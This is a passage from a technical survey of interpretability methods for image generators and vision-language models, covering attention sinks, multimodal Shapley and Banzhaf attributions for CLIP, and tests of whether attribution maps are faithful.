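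A further test copied the queries, keys and values of the template tokens and the prompt tokens separately. Copying only those of the template tokens disrupted the apple early, but the picture drifted towards the default portrait and never became a banana. Copying only those of the prompt tokens left the apple nearly unchanged until almost every block was included. The template tokens therefore help to preserve the object, but the image tokens also hold part of its identity.

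The heads that attend most to the prompt turned out to be largely inert. Li and colleagues switched off 288 heads during the last 80 per cent of the denoising steps in the full model:

| Heads switched off | GenEval score |
|---|---|
| None | 76.1 |
| Those attending most to the prompt | 75.5 |
| Those attending most to the template | 69.6 |
| Random | 51.3 |

Removing heads at random does the most damage, probably because some of those heads pass information between image tokens. Switching off even a few of that kind turned the picture into a mosaic. The heads that attend to the prompt still affect how the picture looks, since removing them lowered a preference score from 9.56 to 9.29, and the test did not remove them during the early steps. Even so, much of the brightness in a word map for this model would come from heads that hardly affect which object appears.

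### Removing sinks from Stable Diffusion 3

A study published two months earlier came to what looks like the opposite conclusion. Wu and Summa (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, removed the most-attended tokens from Stable Diffusion 3 and found that the images matched their prompts as well as before. For each head and denoising step, they calculated the average attention that position $j$ receives from all $N$ positions,

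$$m_j=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}A_{ij},$$

and cut the attention to the highest-scoring position to practically zero. They compared images from the same 553 GenEval prompts and the same seeds, with and without the change. The table gives the change in CLIP similarity to the prompt, which is typically about 0.33 here, and LPIPS, a visual distance that is zero for identical images.

| Positions removed | Change in CLIP similarity | LPIPS |
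|---|---|---|
| Top one, layer 12 | −0.0005 | 0.19 |
| Top one, layers 6, 12 and 18 | +0.0009 | 0.24 |
| Top five, layer 12 | +0.0011 | 0.31 |

All three changes in similarity are below 0.002, the limit Wu and Summa had set for a meaningful difference, but the pictures changed considerably. In a separate test with 64 prompts, Wu and Summa masked the same position in every head of layer 12. LPIPS was 0.35 when that position was the top sink and 0.05 when it was chosen at random. The sinks therefore influenced the layout, viewpoint and style without meaningfully affecting the match to the prompt.

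CLIP similarity is a weak test of whether an image matches its prompt. Chefer and colleagues point out that a picture of a cat alone can score high for "a cat and a dog". But Wu and Summa also tested the match with a model that answers questions about images, and again found no effect of removing the sinks. When they removed more, masking 10 or 50 positions, a learned measure of human preference fell more than it did with random masking, while CLIP similarity stayed the same.

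### Why the two studies disagree

| | Stable Diffusion 3 | Qwen-Image masks |
|---|---|---|
| Text encoder | CLIP and T5, no chat template | Vision-language model with a chat template |
| Tokens tested | Most-attended position in each head | Five template tokens |
| Attention removed | From all tokens to the sink | From the template tokens to the image |
| Where | One or three layers | The first block onwards |
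| Denoising steps | 20 | 1 |
| Measure | Average scores over many images | Whether the object survives |

The tokens may serve different functions in the two models. Nearly all the sinks in Stable Diffusion 3 were text tokens, but Wu and Summa didn't determine whether they were words, padding or markers, and the model has no chat template.

The interventions differ even more. Wu and Summa blocked access to the sinks in only a few layers of Stable Diffusion 3, so the image tokens could still attend to them in the others. If Stable Diffusion 3 also moves the prompt's meaning into the image early, masking layer 12 comes too late to remove it. The Qwen-Image mask interferes at the point where the template tokens would first receive the meaning. The Qwen-Image run also has only one step, so no later step can repair the picture, whereas Stable Diffusion 3 had up to 19 more steps in which to restore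 the object.

The results are therefore compatible, because a token can help to carry the object's identity and still be dispensable in one layer of a longer run. Both studies also found that sinks affect the picture, so it is unsafe to treat them as empty. Neither paper reports a test that could settle the remaining disagreement, which would block the image's attention to these tokens in every layer after the second, in both models and for a full run, and count how often the requested objects appear.

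### Sinks in diffusion and autoregressive generators

A later comparison, which cites both studies, suggests that the type of generator also matters. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models*, examined two diffusion models, FLUX.1 and Z-Image, and one autoregressive model, Infinity-2B. (The first author is Binglei Li, not the Maohua Li of the Qwen-Image study.)

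Infinity-2B generates a picture as a series of finer and finer grids, starting with a single token. That token was the strongest attention sink in 38 per cent of heads and among the top five in every head. In the diffusion models, the first token was the strongest sink in less than 0.5 per cent of heads, and the sinks were mostly in the text, at the boundary between text and image, or in a corner of the picture.

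The share of sinks that were image tokens also rose during denoising, from 41 to 50 per cent in FLUX.1 and from 7 to 13 per cent in Z-Image. These sinks don't appear as bright spots in a word map, because the map shows only attention from image to text. But each row of the joint attention matrix sums to 1, so they leave less attention for the words, by an amount that varies between steps. Two word maps can therefore differ in brightness for reasons unrelated to the words.

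Removing the first token of Infinity-2B from the start lowered its GenEval score from 64.6 to 11.4, while removing it only from the fourth grid onwards lowered the score to 62.9. In FLUX.1, removing frequent attention sinks throughout the run lowered the score only from 67.1 to 64.8. The first token in Infinity-2B is also a coarse version of the whole image, so removing it takes away content as well as a sink. Li and colleagues therefore treat these results as a measure of how sensitive each model is to losing a position, not as proof that the position matters because it is a sink.

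### Maps based on information

Xianghao Kong and colleagues proposed an alternative in 2023 that uses the denoiser's predictions instead of its attention weights. It measures how much a word helps the network to remove noise from each part of a given image. Let $w$ be the word, $c$ the rest of the prompt, and $x_\alpha$ the image after adding noise, where $\alpha$ is the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio. The value of the map at position $j$ is

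$$I_j(w)=\frac12\int\mathbb E\Bigl[\bigl(\hat\epsilon_j(x_\alpha\mid c,w)-\hat\epsilon_j(x_\alpha\mid c)\bigr)^2\Bigr]d\alpha,$$

where $\hat\epsilon_j$ is the predicted noise at that position and the average is over random draws of noise. For a perfect denoiser, averaging over many images and adding up the positions gives the conditional mutual information between word and image, which is the information that the word adds to the rest of the prompt. A real network only approximates this.

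This map can be dark everywhere for the missing frog, because all its values are zero if the predictions with and without "frog" are the same at every position. An attention map would still have a brightest patch. The noisy images are also ordinary inputs for the denoiser, and deleting a word can't rearrange the layout because the picture stays fixed.

This method takes more computation than DAAM, which uses attention weights from the original run. With 50 noise levels and one random draw at each, a 12-word prompt needs 50 predictions for the full prompt and 50 for each deleted word, or 650 in total. The map also shows how the network relates a word to the given image, not how it generated that image.

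Like leave-one-out, this method is weak when words carry overlapping information. In "a yellow banana", deleting "yellow" may change little because the network makes bananas yellow by default, so the map for "yellow" is dim even when the banana is bright yellow. The text encoder's mixing of information between words is less of a problem. Deleting "blue" from "a blue cat" also changes the vector for "cat", so the map for "blue" includes colour information that reaches the image through "cat".

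## Vision-language models and credit shared between image and text

In a vision-language model, the effect of the image can depend on the text, just as the effect of one word can depend on another when they overlap. Suppose a photograph has one important region, a question has one important word, and the target score is 1 when the model is sure of the correct answer. The table shows three invented models.

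| Model | Neither | Region only | Word only | Both | Shapley value of each | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| Adds half a point for each | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| Needs only one of them | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | −1 |

The last column is the score with both, minus the two scores with only one, plus the score with neither. It is zero when the contributions are additive.

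In the model that needs both, the region adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second. In the additive model, it adds ½ either way. SHAP averages over the two orders, so the region and the word get ½ each in every model.

LIME with equal weights also gives ½ everywhere, and its three fits differ only in the constant term, which a heat map leaves out. For integrated gradients, let $x_1$ and $x_2$ run from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). The model that needs both is $x_1x_2$. Its gradient for the region is $x_2$, which averages ½ along the path. The additive model is $(x_1+x_2)/2$, and its gradient for the region is ½ at every point.

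These results are exact, so more samples or steps wouldn't change them. Because each feature gets only one score, the analyst can't separately record the two features' joint effect.

### Fixing the caption or varying both inputs

The problem is particularly serious for dual encoders such as CLIP. In *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024) point out that every term in such a model's score multiplies a value from the image by a value from the text.

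Suppose an image vector is the sum of its patch vectors and a caption vector is the sum of its word vectors, with no rescaling. The dog patch and the word "dog" are both (1, 0), and the ball patch and the word "ball" are both (0, 1). The image and caption vectors are then both (1, 1), and their dot product is 2.

If the analyst fixes the caption and removes only patches, each patch gets a score of 1, which measures how much it adds to the match with that caption. If the analyst removes both patches and words, the Shapley formula divides the same total of 2 among four features, and each patch gets ½. The score is lower because the patches now share credit with the words, not because they matter less.

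Neither version shows which patch goes with which word. Suppose the encoder blends the two patches, so that both become (½, ½). The total is still 2, and each patch still gets 1 with the caption fixed and ½ with both inputs varied. But the dog patch now matches "ball" as well as it matches "dog". Only the scores for patch-word pairs change. The two correct pairs fall from 1 to ½, and the two wrong pairs rise from 0 to ½.

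### Second-order attributions for CLIP

Moeller and colleagues extend integrated gradients to pairs. If $f(a,b)=g(a)\cdot h(b)$ is the score for image $a$ and caption $b$, and $r_a$ and $r_b$ are the baselines, they divide up the same quantity as the last column of the first table:

$$f(a,b)-f(r_a,b)-f(a,r_b)+f(r_a,r_b)=\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}.$$

The attribution for image feature $i$ and text feature $j$ is

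$$A_{ij}=(a-r_a)_i\Bigl(\sum_kJ^a_{ki}J^b_{kj}\Bigr)(b-r_b)_j,\qquad J^a_{ki}=\int_0^1\frac{\partial g_k\bigl(r_a+\alpha(a-r_a)\bigr)}{\partial a_i}\,d\alpha,$$

where $k$ runs over the coordinates of the encoders' output vectors, and $J^b$ is the same integral for the text encoder. Adding up $A_{ij}$ over the coordinates of each patch and word gives one score for every patch-word pair.

The two encoders don't exchange information before the final product, so each needs only its own path. With 50 steps per path, this requires 100 points instead of 2,500 combinations. But each point needs a gradient for every output coordinate, which would mean 51,200 gradients for vectors of length 512. Moeller and colleagues reduce the computation for these gradients by starting from the second-last layer of each encoder instead of the pixels and words. The vectors in that layer already mix information from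 different positions, so the pairs don't correspond exactly to the original patches and words.

The baselines are a black image and a row of padding tokens. The attributions add up to the whole CLIP score only if the three image-text combinations that include a baseline all score close to zero. If the real pair scored 0.30 and each of those combinations scored 0.15, the attributions would sum to 0.15, leaving half of the score unexplained.

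In tests on OpenAI's CLIP, the image patch that the new method linked most strongly to an object's name lay inside the object's labelled box for 79 per cent of objects in COCO, a set of captioned photographs. The figure was 55 per cent for Interaction-CAM, a pairwise version of Grad-CAM, and 35 per cent for InteractionLIME, which fits a pairwise model to masked inputs. Deleting patches in order of importance, with the caption unchanged, gave an area under the score curve of 16.3 for the new method, compared with 20.3 for InteractionLIME and 20.5 for random order (lower is better). When words were deleted instead, the new method and InteractionLIME performed almost equally.

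The result of the box test depends on the model as well as the explanation. For a version of CLIP trained on the public LAION dataset, the share rose from 63 to 83 per cent after the researchers fine-tuned it on COCO, with the attribution method unchanged.

In another test, which needs no masked inputs, they replaced the name of one object in a caption with that of a plausible but wrong one and recomputed the attribution between the new word and the original object's region. The attribution fell in 95 per cent of 100 hand-written COCO examples and in 74 per cent of automatically generated ones. Wrong pairs can also count against a match. In photographs with two named objects, the attribution between one object's name and the other object was negative in 66 per cent of cases. A single score per patch would hide this penalty by adding it to the patch's positive links.

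### Weighted Banzhaf interactions

Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, take the route of SHAP and LIME instead. Their method, FIxLIP, masks random sets of patches and words, records CLIP's score $\nu(M)$ for each set $M$ of visible tokens, and fits a model with a term for every pair:

$$\hat\nu(M)=e_0+\sum_{i\in M}e_i+\sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq M}e_{ij}.$$

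The pairs include two patches or two words as well as a patch and a word. With $n$ tokens in total, the fit minimizes

$$\sum_M p^{|M|}(1-p)^{n-|M|}\bigl(\nu(M)-\hat\nu(M)\bigr)^2.$$

$p$ is the probability that a token stays visible. The smaller CLIP model in the study divides an image into 49 patches, so an average copy keeps about 34 of them at $p=0.7$ and 15 at $p=0.3$. A higher $p$ keeps the inputs closer to normal ones. The resulting pair scores are called weighted Banzhaf interactions, after the Banzhaf value, an alternative to the Shapley value.

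For the invented model that needs both region and word, the fit gives each a score of 0 on its own and the pair a score of 1. The formula $e_i+p\sum_je_{ij}$ converts these scores into an ordinary heat map. At $p=0.5$, the region and the word get ½ each, so the distinction between individual and joint credit is lost again. At $p=0.7$, they get 0.7 each, which sums to 1.4 instead of 1 and so violates completeness.

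An input with 196 image patches and 30 text tokens has 25,425 pairs, so scoring them all takes a lot of computation. Baniecki and colleagues reduce the number by first scoring single tokens and then fitting pairs only among the top ones. Keeping 72 tokens leaves 2,556 pairs.

Encoding masked images and masked captions separately, then combining every image with every caption, saves more time. About 1,450 of each would be enough for the roughly 2.1 million scores used per explanation. These scores provide less information than 2.1 million independent samples would, but the model runs more than 20 times as fast and the whole procedure about 5 times as fast. A model like LLaVA can't use this shortcut because its language model processes the image and question together and has to run again for every combination.

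Baniecki and colleagues tested whether a method links words to the right objects by joining four pictures into one image and writing a caption that named one to four of them. They measured the share of the attribution that has the correct sign, which is positive between a word and its own picture and negative between a word and the other pictures. Random attributions score 0.25. XCLIP is the method of Moeller and colleagues, and Grad-ECLIP is a gradient method that gives each patch or word one score.

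| Method | One object | Two objects | Three objects | Four objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| XCLIP | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP, $p=0.7$ | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Shapley values do worse with every added object because a patch's single score can't be both positive for "dog" and negative for "ball". The test confirms a limit that was already known.

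XCLIP does best with several objects but poorly in a test that removes patches and words together. Baniecki and colleagues think this is because XCLIP leaves out single-token effects and pairs within the image or the caption. Moeller and colleagues' own deletion tests kept one input intact, so the two sets of results don't conflict. XCLIP is suited to finding which region matches a word, and FIxLIP to predicting how the score changes when parts of both inputs are missing.

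Pair scores can also reveal a mistake that a heat map would not show. For a photograph of a doll hanging between two parking meters, FIxLIP's strongest link was between the word "doll" and a patch with the printed word "dollar". At the smaller model size, SigLIP-2, a newer dual encoder, scored 0.89 to 0.90 on the four-picture test, compared with 0.81 to 0.85 for CLIP.

FIxLIP has no terms for interactions among three or more tokens, so it can only approximate the joint effect of "small", "red" and one image patch. It also becomes less faithful as the number of tokens grows. *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (2026) applies FIxLIP to a medical dual encoder, with pieces of words as the text players. A long medical term may be split into several pieces, which spreads its link to one image region over several scores.

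### A share for each modality

Some users want to know only how much a model relies on the picture. Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, compute a Shapley value for every text token and image patch, then add up the absolute values for each modality. The text share is

$$\text{T-SHAP}=\frac{\Phi_T}{\Phi_T+\Phi_I},\qquad \Phi_T=\sum_{j\in\text{text}}|\phi_j|,\quad \Phi_I=\sum_{j\in\text{image}}|\phi_j|,$$

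and the image share is the rest. The measure doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. By contrast, accuracy tests that delete the image can miss a model that uses the picture but misreads it, because the answer is wrong with or without the picture.

On VALSE, a set of captions paired with slightly wrong versions, text's average share of the credit was 51 per cent for CLIP, 42 per cent for LXMERT and 56 to 62 per cent for four versions of ALBEF. LXMERT and ALBEF are encoders that let image and text interact before the final score.

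The models tested in *MM-SHAP* each return a single score. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, extend the measure to models that write an answer. For each generated token, they divide the Shapley values by the sum of their absolute values, then average the results over the answer. On VQA, a set of questions about photographs, the text share was 85 per cent for mPLUG-Owl3, 87 for BakLLaVA, and 89 and 97 for two versions of LLaVA-NeXT. The text share fell by 1 to 30 percentage points when the models explained their answers. All four models have 7 billion parameters and date from 2023 or 2024, so these shares may not hold for current systems.

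A 50 per cent share doesn't show that a model combines image and text, because all three models in the first table have that share, including the one that just adds two separate contributions. CLIP's balance may come from the calculation itself. If the image and caption vectors were sums, as in the dog and ball example, the Shapley formula would split every patch-word product equally between the modalities. If none of those products were negative, the text share would be exactly 50 per cent for any photograph and caption. Parcalabescu and Frank attribute CLIP's balance to its separate encoders, which fits this explanation.

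### What can move the share

Patch size affects the text share because the measure discards signs. Suppose the text tokens have a total of 0.4 and one large patch has a Shapley value of 0.2, so the text share is 67 per cent. If the analyst cuts the patch in two and the halves have values of 0.5 and −0.3, the image total rises to 0.8 and the text share falls to 33 per cent, although the model and the photograph have not changed.

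Parcalabescu and Frank match the number of image patches to the length of the text. Most photographs had 16 patches in the encoder study and 36 in the later study, which used longer prompts. CLIP's 51 per cent and the newer models' 85 to 97 per cent therefore come from different numbers of patches as well as different models and tasks.

Sampling error also affects each modality's share of the credit. With $p$ tokens to mask, the paper samples $2p+1$ coalitions, or about 81 for a typical COCO caption and photograph. This takes 2 to 15 seconds per pair, depending on the model. Because the share is calculated from absolute values, a token with a true value of 0 that is estimated as 0.05 or −0.05 adds 0.05 to its modality every time. These errors therefore don't average out over a dataset, contrary to the paper's argument. When text and image have equally many tokens, this noise moves each share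 towards 50 per cent.

Long answers have the opposite problem, because averaging over tokens keeps the signs of the values. Suppose the text has a value of 0.6 for both words of a two-word answer, while one image patch has 0.4 for one word and −0.4 for the other. The patch averages to zero, so the text share is 100 per cent even though the image mattered for each word.

The text share also doesn't show how large the effects are. Totals of 0.006 for text and 0.004 for the image give a text share of 60 per cent, as do totals of 0.6 and 0.4. One version of ALBEF classified every caption in VALSE as wrong and still had a text share of 62 per cent.

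Questions with guessable answers raise the text's share of the credit. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0 without the question and 0.9 with both the question and the photograph. If the question is about the colour of a banana, and the model gives "yellow" a probability of 0.8 from the question alone, the question gets a credit of 0.85 and the photograph 0.05, a text share of 94 per cent. If the question is about the colour of a car, and that probability is only 0.2, the text share is 61 per cent. The text share can't go below 50 per cent in this two-player version, because the photograph is useless without the question.

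Parcalabescu and Frank leave open whether the high text shares come from the models or from such clues in the questions, and their results don't settle it. They report that the text share rose on a balanced version of the GQA dataset, where answers are harder to guess from the question. If guessing were the main cause, the share should have fallen. Measuring the share from attention weights would not help, since a text sink can take most of the attention whether the model relies on the image or the text.

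### Hiding part of an image

All these methods except the gradient-based one need a way to hide patches. *MM-SHAP* sets their pixels to zero. This changes a sunny beach far more than a night street, so the image's share of the credit can depend on how dark the photograph is. A black square is also a visible object, and a model that writes text may mention it. Grey or blurred patches reduce this contrast, but a blurred patch may still show enough colour to identify a lawn or the sky.

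A patch's measured importance also depends on whether the analyst hides it before or after the image encoder runs. Parcalabescu and Frank mask the pixels before encoding, so no information about them can reach neighbouring patches. Removing image tokens after encoding leaves some of that information in the remaining tokens, so the removed patch seems less important than it was.

The shape of a mask can reveal the object it hides. If an analyst blacks out a giraffe exactly along its outline, the model can still recognize the silhouette. A rectangle hides the outline, but it may also cover part of a zebra next to the giraffe, and the giraffe's attribution score then includes the effect of hiding that part of the zebra.

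### Objects as players

*Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* addresses these problems by assigning credit to whole objects in the image. A segmentation model finds the objects, and PixelSHAP estimates a Shapley value for each one from the vision-language model's written answers when objects are masked. The best masking strategy on most of the paper's measures was a bounding box that avoids covering other objects. PixelSHAP needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so it also works on closed commercial models.

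Scoring objects instead of image tokens greatly reduces the number of coalitions. Ten objects form 1,024 coalitions, few enough to test them all, while LLaVA-1.5 turns a photograph into 576 tokens. But each coalition requires a new answer, so testing all 1,024 with 100-token answers takes 102,400 decoding steps. Shen counts PixelSHAP among the computationally intensive methods. The scores also depend on the segmentation. If it misses a small road sign, the sign gets no score, and if it treats a crowd as one object, the people share one score.

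PixelSHAP keeps the question fixed, so it has the same limitation as removing image patches while keeping CLIP's caption fixed. For "What colour is the car?", it can give the car all the credit without showing that the word "colour" was also needed.

An analyst can directly measure the interaction between an object in the image and a word in the text by removing each separately, then both together, and rescoring the original answer each time. The interaction is the score for the intact input, minus the two scores with one part missing, plus the score with both missing. With 10 objects and 8 words, measuring all 80 pairs takes 1 + 10 + 8 + 80 = 99 runs. This method measures only the effect of removing parts from the full input, so it can miss pairs that matter when other parts are also absent.

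Giving each image and text token a single score can still be useful for changing a model's behaviour. GrAInS, a steering method by Nguyen and colleagues, runs integrated gradients over both kinds of token at once, in 5 to 20 steps. It lowered LLaVA-1.6-7B's hallucination rate on a benchmark of image questions from 0.624 to 0.514. GrAInS still chooses tokens by their separate scores, but it replaces the highest-scoring ones as a group, so its steering directions include effects that those tokens have only in combination.

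## How to test whether an explanation has failed

Suppose a heat map highlights the first sentence of a prompt, but deleting that sentence barely changes the model's answer. The map may be wrong about what the model used. Or it may correctly explain something else, such as why one word of the answer followed the previous word. The test may also be faulty, for example because a later sentence repeats the deleted information.

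Many researchers never test the explanation methods they propose. Of about 300 papers that proposed such methods, a third offered only anecdotal evidence, according to a count cited in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025).

### Matching the test to the question

Nguyen's rule for testing any Attribution Contract is to change only the features that can receive attribution, keep everything else fixed, and measure the change in the score that the map explains.

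Suppose a model summarizes a company report and writes "profits fell", and an attribution map for "fell" ranks the model's own word "profits" first. The right test of the map is to hide "profits" and recompute the model's score for "fell". Deleting sentences from the report instead may make the map seem to fail, because the deletions never touch its top-ranked word.

To test an explanation of a whole answer, the analyst changes the prompt and has the model rescore the original answer, because generating a new answer would test something else. If the explanation attributes the output to denoising stages, the analyst has to perturb a stage and run the remaining steps to the end, because deleting words from the prompt doesn't test the effect of a stage.

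### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test removes features in the order the map ranks them, most important first, and rescores the output after each removal. Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.9 with three sentences in the prompt. Removing them in the map's order lowers this to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, an average of 0.2. If random orders average 0.4, the map has ranked influential sentences near the top. An insertion test starts with everything removed and restores the features in the same order, so the score should rise quickly if the map is good.

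Nguyen compared integrated gradients with five random orders on the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE, changing 12 positions per target. Integrated gradients did better than random on 91 per cent of targets for deletion and 78 per cent for insertion. An uninformative ranking would do so about half the time, so these rankings were informative, but doing better than random order is a weak test.

The advantage over random order correlated only weakly with the completeness residual (rank correlation −0.26 for deletion and −0.22 for insertion). Completeness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful attribution. Multiplying every attribution by ten destroys completeness but leaves the ranking intact, and a method can satisfy completeness without explaining anything by assigning the whole change in score to one arbitrary token.

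Deletion tests, like SHAP and LIME, have the weakness of relying on inputs with parts missing. If deleting a word breaks the prompt, that can raise the word's attribution, and repeating the deletion in the test can then seem to confirm it, as in the tests of MExGen. Leave-one-out is even guaranteed to do best at the first step, because it ranks first the unit whose removal lowers the score most. Rawal and colleagues argue that a test should not make the same assumptions as the method it evaluates.

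Repeating the test with a different replacement exposes some of these errors. When Liu and colleagues replaced tokens with padding instead of zero vectors on Gemma 3 4B, integrated gradients lost its lead. If two reasonable replacements give opposite results, the test can't show which map is better.

Rawal and colleagues' test, AXE, uses other examples in the dataset, rather than artificial inputs, to measure how well the top-ranked features predict the model's output. They developed it for tables of data, where every example has the same columns, whereas two prompts may have no words in common. A feature can also score well on AXE without influencing the output. If a model uses only income, and rent rises exactly with income, an explanation that highlights rent could score as well as one that highlights income.

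To test an explanation of how a generator produced an image, the analyst has to change the prompt, the noise or an intermediate state and run the remaining steps again. Masking pixels in the finished image and running a classifier on it shows what the classifier uses, because the generator has already finished running.

### Scores that reward keeping more words

Soft-perturbation tests try to avoid the abrupt damage of deletion. They treat each word's attribution $s_i$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, as the probability of keeping that word, and replace the other embeddings with zeros. Two measures then compare the model's next-token probabilities before and after:

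$$\text{Soft-NS}=\frac{\max(0,\,H_0-H_{\text{kept}})}{H_0},\qquad \text{Soft-NC}=\frac{H_{\text{removed}}}{H_0}.$$

$H$ is the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. $H_0$ is the distance when every embedding is zero. $H_{\text{kept}}$ is the distance when each word is kept with probability $s_i$, and $H_{\text{removed}}$ is the distance when each word is removed with probability $s_i$. If $H_0$ is 0.8 and $H_{\text{kept}}$ is 0.6, Soft-NS is 0.25.

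Huang and Chan (2026) found in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that these measures depend on how many words a method keeps. In the extreme case, a map that gives every word a score of 1 keeps the whole text and gets a perfect Soft-NS, even though it doesn't rank any word above another.

On film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B, random scores kept an average of 80 words and had a Soft-NS of 0.132. Integrated gradients and three other gradient-based methods kept 18 to 21 words and scored between 0.086 and 0.089. Only Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, beat random scores, keeping 62 words and scoring 0.138.

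Their correction makes every method keep the same expected share of words, $\pi$. It raises all the scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi,$$

where $m$ is the number of words. For example, scores of 0.81 and 0.09 have an average of 0.45. With $\alpha=½$ they become 0.9 and 0.3, which average 0.6, and their order stays the same. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and calculate the area under the resulting curve.

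After the correction, random scores had the lowest average Soft-NS on both Llama and Mistral. On one model they got 0.427, while the other methods got 0.459 to 0.505. The corrected Soft-NC separated methods less well, and random scores still beat some established methods on each model. Most methods beat random scores only when more than half of the words remained. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models needed that much context or the methods had ranked the most important words incorrectly.

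Even with the correction, zeroed embeddings are not normal inputs. The corrected test also depends on the spacing of the scores, not just their order, since two maps with the same ranking can keep different words at the same $\pi$. Pramanik and colleagues' test of HETA and Ghasemi Madani and colleagues' test of Noiser also perturb embeddings according to attribution scores, so differences in how much text each method keeps may explain part of the reported gains.

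### Randomized weights

In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed checking whether a map depends on what the model has learned. They replaced the weights of image classifiers with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working backwards, and recomputed the maps. Maps from guided backpropagation, a method that drops negative gradients during backpropagation, hardly changed and mostly reproduced edges in the photograph. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test because they did change.

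A language model with random weights writes gibberish, so the analyst has to keep the trained model's answer and recompute the map for that answer using the random weights. This can expose patterns that come from the architecture. For example, suppose a causal model spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens available at each position. In a four-token text, the first token receives 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ = 2.08 units of attention in total, and the last receives ¼. A map of total attention received would therefore rank the first token highest even before training.

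A randomized denoiser never produces a recognizable picture, so the analyst should run it on a noisy image saved from the original generation. Many U-Nets have connections that carry detail directly from early to late layers, so if the map still shows an object's outline, that outline may come from the saved image rather than from anything the model learned.

If a map is used to explain learned behaviour, failing this test is serious evidence against it, but passing proves little, because a map of random numbers calculated from the weights would also change completely.

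### Planted causes

An analyst can test an explanation method by planting a known cause in a model and checking whether the method identifies it. For example, the analyst can fine-tune a language model to end its answer with a fixed phrase whenever the prompt contains a rare code word, or an image generator to add a blue border whenever the prompt contains a nonsense word. Before testing any explanation, the analyst has to confirm that adding and removing the word changes the output, because a model may not use a pattern that was in its training data.

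Non-causes, such as Vitale and colleagues' sentence about zebras, are useful too, but they can reveal only false alarms.

In a 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues planted misleading signals in classifiers' training images. The explanation methods they tested were poor at revealing a signal that the user didn't already know about, especially one with no clear location, such as a blurred background. Some attribution maps also wrongly suggested that a model relied on a signal. A border planted in a generator's training images would be an easy case, like a visible tag in a photograph, because it has a clear location. Finding it wouldn't show that a method can also find a diffuse effect such as style.

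The known answer also has to be the features the model uses, rather than the features that carry information about the target. Suppose an object's brightness combines a useful signal with the room's lighting, while a background patch shows only the lighting. A model can subtract the patch's brightness from the object's to recover the signal. A faithful map should then include the patch, even though the patch alone carries no information about the correct class. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained models to separate such influences and concluded that explanations depend on how much a feature stands out rather than on how informative it is.

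### Overlap with object masks

DAAM and TAM compared a map's brightest area with the labelled object, so this overlap test works for images a model generates as well as images it describes. For text, the equivalent test compares the words an explanation highlights with the words people have marked as important.

A high overlap between a map and the "correct" region shows only that the map locates the object. Rawal and colleagues argue that this region stays the same whichever model the analyst explains, so a map can score lower for correctly showing that a model relied on the background.

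Photographers also tend to put the subject in the middle, so a fixed central patch is a useful control to compare with a map. Suppose the patch covers the central half of the picture, and an object inside it covers 30 per cent of the picture. The area they share is 0.3 of the picture and the area they cover together is 0.5. Dividing the first by the second gives an overlap of 60 per cent, although the patch uses no information from the model.

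### What the impossibility theorems prove

Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved in 2024 that attributions from complete and linear methods, such as SHAP and integrated gradients, can be no better than guessing for some questions. A method is linear in this sense if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

The analyst must use the attributions alone to decide between two claims about the model's behaviour close to one input, for example whether a small increase in a feature would raise or lower the score. The possible models must be varied enough that behaviour near the input doesn't restrict behaviour farther away, and the baseline must lie outside the nearby region. Under these conditions, every decision rule satisfies

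$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1.$$

Sensitivity is the rule's lowest probability of accepting the claim across models for which the claim is true. Specificity is its lowest probability of rejecting the claim across models for which the claim is false. If the rule just tosses a coin, its sensitivity and specificity add up to 1.

Integrated gradients can give a feature the same attribution in two models even when a small change to that feature moves their scores in opposite directions. For example, two models each have a single feature, with a baseline of 0 and an input value of 1. Model A's score rises steadily from 0 to 1. Model B's score rises from 0 to 1.2 when the feature reaches 0.8, then falls to 1 at the input and keeps falling beyond it. Completeness requires attributions to sum to the change in score between the baseline and the input, so the feature's attribution is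 1 in both models. However, a small increase from the current input raises A's score and lowers B's.

The theorem doesn't make that attribution false, because 1 is the correct difference from the baseline. It also doesn't show that the worst case is typical of trained models, and it doesn't cover methods that fail to satisfy completeness, such as Grad-CAM. The question about A and B is easy to answer by running each model again with a slightly higher value. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of direct evaluation once the task is clear.

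Nguyen points out that the theorem doesn't apply to integrated gradients on OLMoE, because the theorem requires completeness and the method isn't complete there. This isn't evidence that the method answers local questions better.

*The Attribution Impossibility* describes Bilodeau's result as proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist, which is wrong, since SHAP has both. The paper's own theorem concerns correlated features and retraining. It proves that if retraining can reverse the order of two features, no ranking can be faithful (it follows each model's attribution scores), stable (it is the same for all the models) and complete (it has no ties) at once. The proof is that if one model scores income above debt and another scores debt above income, any single ranking without ties contradicts one of them.

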